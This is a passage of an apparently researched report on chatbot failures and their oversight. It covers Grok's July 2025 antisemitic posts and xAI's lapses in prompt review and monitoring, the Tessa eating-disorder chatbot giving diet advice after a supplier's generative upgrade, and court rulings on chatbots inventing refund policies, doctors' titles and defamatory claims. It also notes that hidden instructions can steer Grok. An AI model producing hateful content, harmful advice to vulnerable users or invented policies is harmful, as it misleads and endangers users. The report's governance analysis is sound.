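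That example is evidence against manipulation being the full explanation. It is weaker evidence against xAI's later account, because an instruction not to fear giving offence could lead Grok to make an offensive remark that nobody in the thread had asked for.

We can't tell from screenshots how often this happened. The blogger thezvi points out in *No, Grok, No* that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous may have been prompted. People also share the most shocking replies, and X deleted many of the originals. A fair estimate would require a random sample of Grok's replies from those 16 hours, each with the full text the model received, and xAI is the obvious source.

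It is also unclear whether the restored instructions were the only cause. The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange Grok posts dating back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed. Those earlier posts must have had another cause, though they were not necessarily antisemitic. Thezvi, writing before xAI gave its explanation, thought the published "politically incorrect" line was too mild to produce such extreme results and suspected that xAI had retrained the model.

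On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, according to *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025). Lim later wrote, however, that the underlying model had remained unaffected. Both statements could be true if the model had learned hateful material in training and the old instructions drew it out.

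The best public evidence for xAI's explanation is that the problem seems to have been limited to X. The private Grok remained available, and thezvi found no reports of it behaving the same way. This suggests that something in the public bot's configuration was responsible, though it doesn't show which part. The ablation results would be much stronger evidence, but xAI described the experiments without publishing how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line of the instructions.

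### Were the earlier remedies in force?

| Remedy | Promised | State at the next incident |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction about Musk and Trump | February | Removed, but in May someone could still change the prompt by going around code review |
| Publish system prompts | May | Partly in force in July. The public could read the 6 July edit but not the old instructions that xAI blamed |
| Prevent edits without review | May | Unknown. The July change came through code, and xAI has not said who reviewed it |
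| Monitor Grok around the clock | May | Unknown. The faulty update stayed live for about 16 hours |

Publishing the prompts let outsiders read and discuss the 6 July edit before the worst posts spread, but it covered only the text that xAI chose to upload. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people did not appear in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI automatically update the public copy whenever a new prompt goes live, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

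The monitoring team's performance is harder to judge because nobody outside xAI knows when the first hateful reply appeared. By the company's timeline, though, staff noticed the problem before noon and left the bot running until after 3 PM. A team that needs more than three hours to stop harmful replies it can see lacks either the authority or a quick way to stop them.

In a letter on 21 July, the senators and representatives asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May. Senator Jacky Rosen later told a hearing that the company had failed to answer any of the letter's questions, according to her office's *Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using AI Bot*. Lim's August letter was a reply to a different group of lawmakers. Jewish Insider's report on that reply covers the steps xAI took after the July posts but does not mention the checks promised in May.

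### What xAI has changed since

After the July posts, xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published the bot's new prompt. It also reran the kinds of threads that had triggered the bad replies, and announced better monitoring tools and further checks before release. It gave few details of those checks, so outsiders can verify little beyond the published prompt.

xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt on 8 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* found a similar line in the revised instructions, which now required empirical evidence for such claims. The company evidently did not regard that line as the main cause.

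Another problem appeared within days in the newly released Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's events and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had written on the subject. Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, shows the lines xAI added to stop this, including an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. xAI soon had to add "even when asked" to that instruction.

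xAI acknowledged that these were quick repairs. It wrote in a comment inside the prompt, quoted by The Decoder (2025), that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

xAI has kept publishing prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists those for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds for software developers. The same assessment found no such disclosure for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. On this one measure, xAI is more open than several of its competitors.

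SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI. In its 2026 share filing, SpaceX warned investors that Grok features could produce misinformation and abusive or discriminatory content, according to Gizmodo, but the warning does not show that anyone has brought the danger under control. SpaceX also disclosed investigations into sexualised images, which raise separate questions about safeguards.

### Two earlier cases

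The risk of letting a chatbot learn its behavior from the public was well known by 2025. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X) in March 2016. Within 24 hours, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. In its apology, Microsoft wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Tay was a new product, so the control that failed was the review before release.

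The DPD case is closer to Grok's July failure. In January 2024, a British customer who could not get help with a missing parcel persuaded the delivery company's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It switched off the AI part of the chat. DPD did not explain what the update had changed, so the cause of the error is less certain than its timing.

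### A sound procedure for changes

Software companies have long taken standard precautions when changing live systems. A chatbot's deployer can apply them to every change that affects the text the model receives, whether in a prompt, a setting or code.

Changing a live chatbot's prompt should require two people. One proposes the change and explains its purpose, and the other must approve it before it goes live. The May 2025 incident shows why a written rule is not enough. Only the release software should have permission to change the live prompt, and it should reject any change that doesn't name both people, so that an employee has no direct way to skip the review.

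Requiring a second approver offers little protection when the owner wants the change. The New York Times found that some of xAI's edits followed Musk's complaints about Grok's answers. Jewish Insider reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon, which had just agreed to buy a version of Grok, whether Musk could alter it on his own. Controls on editing can prevent an unauthorised political slant, but they won't stop an authorised one unless the deployer also tests for bias and blocks releases that fail.

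The deployer then runs regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. These tests compare the old and new versions' replies to the same set of conversations. For a public bot, the set should include hostile threads and every conversation that caused an earlier incident.

The tests have to use the complete text that the model will receive, because the prompt file may be only part of it. The software can also compare that text with the approved version each time it runs, and stop if it finds an extra line. This check could have caught the old instructions in July before Grok wrote any replies.

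Tests on a fixed set still miss rare failures. Suppose a change makes one reply in 1,000 hateful. The chance of seeing at least one hateful reply in n independent tests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 500 tests, the chance is about 39%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tests, and a person or an automated check has to recognise the bad reply when it appears.

The deployer therefore releases the change to a small share of users first. Suppose the bot writes 100,000 replies an hour, 1% of them come from the new version, and about one in 1,000 of the new version's replies is hateful. The new version will then post about one hateful reply an hour. If software restores the old version after the third, the trial will last about three hours. Had every user received the new version for 16 hours, the bot would have posted about 1,600 hateful replies.

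Automatic reversal depends on a filter that can recognise hateful text, and filters make mistakes. A filter that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies would also reach three flags in about three hours, even if nothing was wrong with the change. An A/B test would be a better trial, with the change reversed if the difference in flag rates between the two versions is too large to be chance. A single reply that praises Hitler should be enough to stop the trial, regardless of the flag rates.

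The previous version of the instructions has to be ready to run, and staff on duty at night need permission to restore it without first reaching an executive. Restoring it does not remove what the bot has already posted. Two days after xAI disabled @grok, three members of Congress were still asking Musk to take posts down. A deployer that records which version of the instructions was in use for each reply can find every reply generated under the faulty version and remove it without waiting for complaints.

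## Changes made by a supplier: the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot

xAI changed its own chatbot, so it could have reviewed every edit before release. A deployer that relies on a supplier may not even know that its chatbot has changed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, says this happened with Tessa, a chatbot on its website that was meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers wrote Tessa's replies and tested it in a trial. The supplier, Cass, later added software that could compose new replies, and in May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who had come to ask about eating disorders.

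### The scripted programme

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change harmful habits of thought. The course worked, but The Hospitalist (2022) reported that its trained moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the course hard to offer widely. With NEDA funding, a team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft turned the course into eight scripted conversations and ran them on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

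*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa's developers reviewed its transcripts monthly for six months, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Some of the scripted replies were bad. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". The team replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but the new reply still did not address the danger.

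X2AI's platform also supplied parts of Tessa that the researchers had not written, including a crisis module. When a user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", the module was triggered and Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts. Fixes could also cause new faults. For example, after the team introduced a reminder across the system, some users could no longer unsubscribe.

Chan and colleagues concluded that somebody must keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is "finalized", because any later change can introduce a fault. They also recommended tracking every change and agreeing on clear expectations with the technology partner. They published this advice in January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa. The advice required little time, since reading the transcripts had taken the team at most 60 hours in six months, plus time for meetings and repairs.

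### What the trial measured

The team reported its randomised trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). It assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months.

| Outcome, Tessa compared with the waiting list | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger fall (d = −0.20) | Larger fall (d = −0.19) |
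| Belief in thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger fall (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The statistic d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The odds ratios make the effect look larger than it is. If 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed well (odds of 4 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 89% of the Tessa group stayed well. That would still be a valuable result for a cheap programme.

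Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advises NEDA on research, told The Hospitalist that testing Tessa against a waiting list made it hard to know how the chatbot compared with other kinds of help. The developers also screened out women who already appeared to have an eating disorder, so the trial provided no evidence about them.

It isn't clear whether NEDA kept to that limit. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered Tessa to at-risk visitors but not to people it judged to have a disorder. Before the launch, however, Fitzsimmons-Craft had told The Hospitalist that NEDA would offer Tessa to both groups.

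### Why the trial no longer covered Tessa

Later in 2022, Cass added a generative AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, the company's chief executive, called it an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a "systems upgrade". From then on, a user who asked something outside the script could receive an answer that no eating-disorder specialist had read.

The trial had measured how one particular set of replies affected one group of women. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn against assuming that a rule-based chatbot's results will hold for an AI chatbot, or that an AI chatbot's results will still hold after an upgrade. They also question whether Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge whether a user's comment was positive or negative. That is a fair point, but the earlier AI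 only chose among replies that people had written. Although it could choose badly, experts could read every possible reply in advance.

Tessa kept its name and its place on NEDA's website, which made it easy to keep citing the old evidence. Even after the bad advice came to light, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told The Register that the trial had proved the system "helpful and safe" (*Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice*, 2023).

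Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), two of whom helped develop Tessa, argue in *From Skepticism to Support* that specialised AI built by experts can help people at risk, while general-purpose AI often produces harmful content in reply to prompts about eating disorders. They may well be right, but experts built Tessa too, and their work no longer protected users once the supplier could add replies without their involvement.

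### Two earlier warnings

In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Rauws says the text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it.

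Both could be right if the text came from elsewhere on Cass's platform, though nobody has shown that it did. Either way, seven months before the scandal Tessa had given a user advice that its designers disowned, so NEDA had good reason to ask Cass for a full list of what Tessa could tell people.

The second warning is disputed. Rauws says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer that fell outside its guidelines, and that this one did come from the generative feature. Thompson told Michigan Public that she didn't know which event he meant. Rauws declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. If his account is correct, somebody at NEDA saw a generated answer months before May but may not have known that software had written it.

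### The closure of the helpline

NEDA also ran a helpline, staffed by a few paid workers and many volunteers, that nearly 70,000 people used in its last full year. In March 2023 the paid workers voted 4–0 to join a union, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) certified the result on 27 March, according to the NLRB docket *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). Four days later, NEDA told the workers it was closing the helpline. One of them called the decision retaliation in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023).

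NEDA denied this and gave other reasons, reported in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, and many came from people in crisis, whom the volunteers were not trained to help. Replies could take 6 to 11 days, and new reporting duties had raised the charity's insurance costs. The union filed a charge over the layoffs but withdrew it on 31 May (NLRB, *NEDA*, 2023), so the board never ruled on it.

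NEDA also denies that Tessa replaced the helpline. Tessa had been on the website for more than a year, and Fitzsimmons-Craft agreed that it was a separate service that could not do the staff's work. But in a recording of the March call, NEDA's board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa". An email to volunteers also described a pivot to an automated resource. Thompson later said that NEDA might have conflated two separate decisions in its announcements. The denial is convincing insofar as Tessa could not do the helpline's work, but it is harder to reconcile with what NEDA told its staff.

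Whatever NEDA intended, closing the helpline was likely to send different people to Tessa with different questions. Some would already have an eating disorder, like many of the helpline's callers. This change in users was a reason for a new release review, even if the software had stayed the same.

### The advice of May 2023

News of the closure prompted many people to try Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to tell her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and that she should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories each day than her body used. It also suggested that she weigh herself regularly and use a tool to measure her body fat.

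When Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she hated her body, as her patients often do, the chatbot gave her the same weekly target. She told Scripps News, in WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, that a focus on losing weight "is really what fuels the eating disorder". Counting calories and weighing oneself can also be part of the illness.

Doctors consider this advice generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, so it would probably have passed a test for factual accuracy. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the generative feature drew only on authoritative sources and that the weight-loss advice came with a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. Those precautions did not address the danger of giving ordinary diet advice to users of an eating-disorder chatbot.

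NEDA's head of communications at first called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots, according to a Daily Dot report in the AI Incident Database. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down, but the generative feature had been live for at least five months.

Thompson said Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is 0.1%, but the total presumably includes users' own messages, and most messages gave Tessa no reason to discuss dieting. Among people who asked about weight, the share who got harmful advice must have been higher, perhaps much higher. Thompson also said that none of the 5,200 earlier users had complained,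 which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

NEDA initially blamed outsiders. It claimed in a statement to Cheddar that someone had "hacked" Tessa, and Thompson wrote to VentureBeat about "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". Many people were testing it that weekend, and some may have tried to provoke it. But Maxwell's opening question was ordinary, and an eating-disorder charity should expect visitors to ask about weight.

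### What NEDA and Cass dispute

Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that the charity "did not and would not have approved" it. These statements could both be true, because a contract can permit upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one. Outsiders would need to see the contract and the two organisations' correspondence to tell whether either broke an obligation.

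NEDA's claim that it didn't know is plausible. Days before the incident, Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* quoted the charity's spokesperson as saying that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways". Users could easily disprove that, so NEDA had little to gain from lying. Cass was unclear at first. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. Rauws later confirmed that Cass had added generative AI to Tessa the year before.

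The generative feature probably wrote the diet advice, but nobody has published logs that prove it. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and thought the replies looked AI-generated, but she could not tell whether the cause was a bug or "a feature turned on". There is no public evidence that anyone became ill because of the advice. The known recipients were mostly people testing Tessa, some of whom said the advice would have set back their own recovery.

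### Terms that would have closed the gap

Cass controlled the software, while NEDA knew who its visitors were and the researchers knew which words could hurt them. By May 2023, Fitzsimmons-Craft no longer took part in Tessa's development, so the people best able to judge new replies were not there to review them. A deployer may be liable to its users whatever its supplier did, so it needs a contract that gives it control over the chatbot.

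The contract should require the supplier to give written notice before any change to what the chatbot can tell users, including changes it makes for all its customers. The supplier should explain the effect of the change, for example that Tessa will now compose answers that NEDA's experts have not approved, rather than just call it a "systems upgrade".

NEDA also needed a right to refuse changes, with silence counting as refusal. Such a right is of little use unless the supplier must keep the old version running for a reasonable period, because otherwise the deployer can refuse only by closing its service. NEDA did not pay for Tessa, which probably gave it little bargaining power. Cass might reasonably have declined to maintain an old version for free, but NEDA could then have decided whether to pay, find another supplier or do without a chatbot.

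The deployer should retest the chatbot before approving a change, and bigger changes need more testing. A spelling correction needs only a quick check, but a scripted chatbot that starts composing answers is effectively a new product. A random sample of messages can miss a rare fault, but a few dozen questions about dieting and body hatred would probably have found this one. Such tests can reveal harmful advice, but NEDA would have needed another trial to claim that the new Tessa prevented eating disorders.

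The deployer also needs access to logs that show which version of the chatbot wrote each reply and whether the reply was scripted. That record could have settled the argument about Ostroff's snacks. The developers' reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, and at that pace they could have read all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend in no more than about 13 hours. The contract should specify how to remove personal details from the logs, so that privacy does not prevent the deployer from investigating.

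Software can do part of this work for a scripted chatbot by comparing each outgoing message with the list of approved replies and holding back any that isn't on it. This check could have stopped the first generated answer, even if Cass had given no notice.

Finally, the contract should name a person at the deployer who can switch the chatbot off without asking the supplier, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Either of them should be able to act on a credible screenshot and investigate afterwards. When Maxwell complained, a senior NEDA employee first responded by publicly disputing her account.

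Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. Their approval would cover only the version they checked, so unless NEDA had the right to refuse later changes, the next upgrade could leave it with a version they had not checked.

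## Wrong answers about company policy and who is liable

NEDA and Cass disagreed about who had approved the software behind Tessa's advice. A simpler question is whether a company has to pay when its chatbot's wrong answer loses a customer money. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a dispute over about $880. Courts in Germany and China have since considered similar questions and reached different results.

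### How a chatbot comes to contradict its owner's rules

In a rule-based chatbot, the most likely cause of a wrong policy answer is an outdated script. Suppose an airline accepts refund requests for 90 days, and an employee writes that into a prewritten reply. Two years later the airline changes the policy and updates its website but forgets the chatbot. The chatbot will give the old answer to everyone who asks until someone edits the text. To prevent this, the airline can keep a list of every place where it states the policy and make one person responsible for updating them all.

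A generative chatbot that uses retrieval can give a wrong answer even if every document is correct. It may retrieve a passage about a different fare or country because that passage resembles the question more closely than the right one does. It may also retrieve only part of a rule, such as a discount without the exception stated in the next passage.

When no document answers the question, the model may still make up an answer. A plausible refund policy is easy to produce because so many companies have one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this gap-filling "confabulation", though most people call it hallucination too. The customer can't tell the invention from a real policy because it arrives through the company's own support channel. Answers about the law can fail in the same ways, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

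### What happened to Jake Moffatt

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it would not consider requests made after the trip.

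Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could apply afterwards. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the flight home.

Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The representative also wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

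By then the airline had a screenshot of the wrong answer, the correct policy and its own employee's admission. A person had reviewed the incident and understood it. The review led to a note about fixing the chatbot for future customers but nothing for the customer who had reported the problem.

### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal without a lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. A seller commits this wrong when it fails to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and somebody loses money by relying on them. Moffatt had to show that each of the claim's five elements was more likely true than not.

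| Element | Facts that met it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was providing a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's bereavement page, and a representative had admitted the "misleading words" |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
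| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price, and had looked into the discount and pursued the refund accordingly |

Rivers gave the least reasoning for the finding of negligence. A careful company can still make a mistake, so one wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets how little Rivers explained this point. He suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, but the airline gave no such description. A deployer that wants to use this defence needs records of its tests and changes from before the dispute began.

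### The airline's defences

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

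The principle dates back to at least 1972. Sookman cites an American case from that year in which the court held an insurance company to a renewal that its computer had issued.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. This was the better defence, because the link was in the chatbot's reply. But Rivers found that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Readers would also probably expect a link on the words "bereavement fares" to give further details about the fares, and wouldn't take it as a warning that the sentence around it may be false.

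Finally, the airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. It described those terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers found that the airline had not proved a contractual defence.

### Did a language model invent the policy?

The tribunal had no evidence that the misinformation was an AI hallucination, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Many accounts still treat the case as an example of AI hallucination. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, attributes the misinformation to an "AI chatbot", and PYMNTS covers the case under a heading about hallucinations.

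An airline spokesperson said after the ruling that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. This is plausible because Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the tribunal had no chance to test the statement. *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have used prewritten replies, one of which was inaccurate or out of date.

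If they are right, the mistake was easier to prevent than a hallucination. An employee who compared the script with the policy page could have found the wrong sentence before any customer saw it.

### How the tribunal worked out the damages

Moffatt was entitled to the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. The only evidence of that fare was Moffatt's account of the phone call. Air Canada was best placed to prove a different figure and didn't, so Rivers inferred that it had no helpful evidence and accepted $380 each way. He then added the fixed charges and taxes that a bereavement ticket would also have carried. These are the line items from the decision, in Canadian dollars, with the totals worked out again:

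| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, charges and tax paid | 695.00 + 62.12 + 37.86 = 794.98 | 681.00 + 67.12 + 97.26 = 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare, charges and tax | 380.00 + 62.12 + 22.11 = 464.23 | 380.00 + 67.12 + 58.13 = 505.25 | 969.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | **670.88** |

Rivers awarded $650.88, which is $20 too little because two of his figures were each wrong by $10. He put the cost of the first bereavement ticket at $474.23, which is $10 too high, and the total that Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36, which is $10 too low. The award is that total minus $979.48, his figure for the two bereavement tickets. The second error also led him to change a correct figure. Moffatt had calculated that the price paid was $880.36 more than two fares of $380, and Rivers changed the difference to $870.36.

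Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The airline asked to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted the coupon, and Rivers refused the deduction.

### Limits of the ruling

The tribunal handles small claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*), and its decisions do not bind courts in Canada or anywhere else. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone, and an employee represented the airline. A company with more money at stake would probably have brought expert evidence and a copy of its contract.

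Air Canada also does not seem to have relied on a disclaimer, a notice warning that information may be wrong or denying responsibility for it. Rivers therefore had no reason to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The airline did not try to shift the cost to a supplier either. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine considered it an open question in Canada whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract.

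Lawyers elsewhere still cite *Moffatt* because they have few local cases. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African ruling on a company's chatbot as of October 2026, but thought courts there might well follow similar reasoning.

### A German clinic's invented specialists

A ruling of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, fills some of the gaps left by *Moffatt*. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments and is run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, its chatbot stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", and then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

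The consumer association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the full judgment. Aesthetify said an outside company had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions. The association did not accept this account of how the chatbot worked, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claims about the two doctors. At some point the website had truthfully advertised other doctors at the clinic as specialists. The chatbot may have retrieved those passages and attached the title to the wrong people, but the court did not investigate the cause.

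Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges held that it was a technical tool under the clinic's control. The strongest evidence for this was that Aesthetify changed the chatbot after the association complained. It switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and a filter that removed the word from replies. The judges reasoned that the clinic could have done this before launch. They also thought it should have expected the question, because people considering cosmetic treatment care about a doctor's qualifications.

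The clinic's other argument, which resembled a disclaimer, was that users know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway. The judges found no evidence that users generally distrust AI and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted chatbots.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the Hamm and *Moffatt* decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a website. Both outcomes are consistent with that view, but the legal tests were very different. The German association was enforcing a law against misleading commercial practices, so it did not have to prove that the clinic was negligent or that any patient had lost money. It won €260 in costs and an order barring the clinic from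 repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for violations.

The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the clinic had permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

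### Can a disclaimer protect the company?

Two other German cases concern false statements about third parties, not advice to customers. In one, a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable after the chatbot falsely claimed on X that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

In the other case, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams, but none of the web pages Google cited made that connection. The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

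Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. They compared the summaries to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate for people who read no further. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the ruling as the kind of accountability that AI needs.

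ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that Google would appeal and that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient. The judgment does not go that far. The judges rejected an argument about what users generally know and noted that the summary itself contained no sign that it might be unreliable. A court could still give some weight to a prominent warning beside the answer.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China gave such warnings considerable weight in December 2025. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the promise did not express the company's own intention,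 the user could not reasonably rely on it, and he had shown no actual loss. The company had also put clear warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had taken the industry's usual steps to improve accuracy. Neither side appealed.

The Chinese ruling differs from *Moffatt* partly because the chatbots do different jobs. A general-purpose chatbot receives questions about everything, and the Chinese court thought the company was not technically able to check every answer. An airline's chatbot answers questions about the airline, which knows its own refund rules and can check the chatbot's answers against them. The Chinese court also expected more from services that extend to healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. Emotional companionship also features in American lawsuits over deaths and self-harm.

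A company that puts a disclaimer on its support chatbot should expect limited protection. A clear warning may help show that the company took care, or that a customer should have checked a surprising answer. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep dated versions of their warnings so they can prove what users saw. But a bereaved customer who reads that "answers may be wrong" still doesn't know which sentence to doubt, and the company could have put the same effort into correcting that sentence.

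### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor is an AI-assisted program for writing code. In April 2025, some of its users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and a reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a security measure. Sam was a chatbot, and the policy did not exist. The user posted about the reply on Reddit, and other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

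Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response. In a later apology on the forum Hacker News, he blamed the logouts on a bug that affected people with slow connections. Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI-written replies to support emails.

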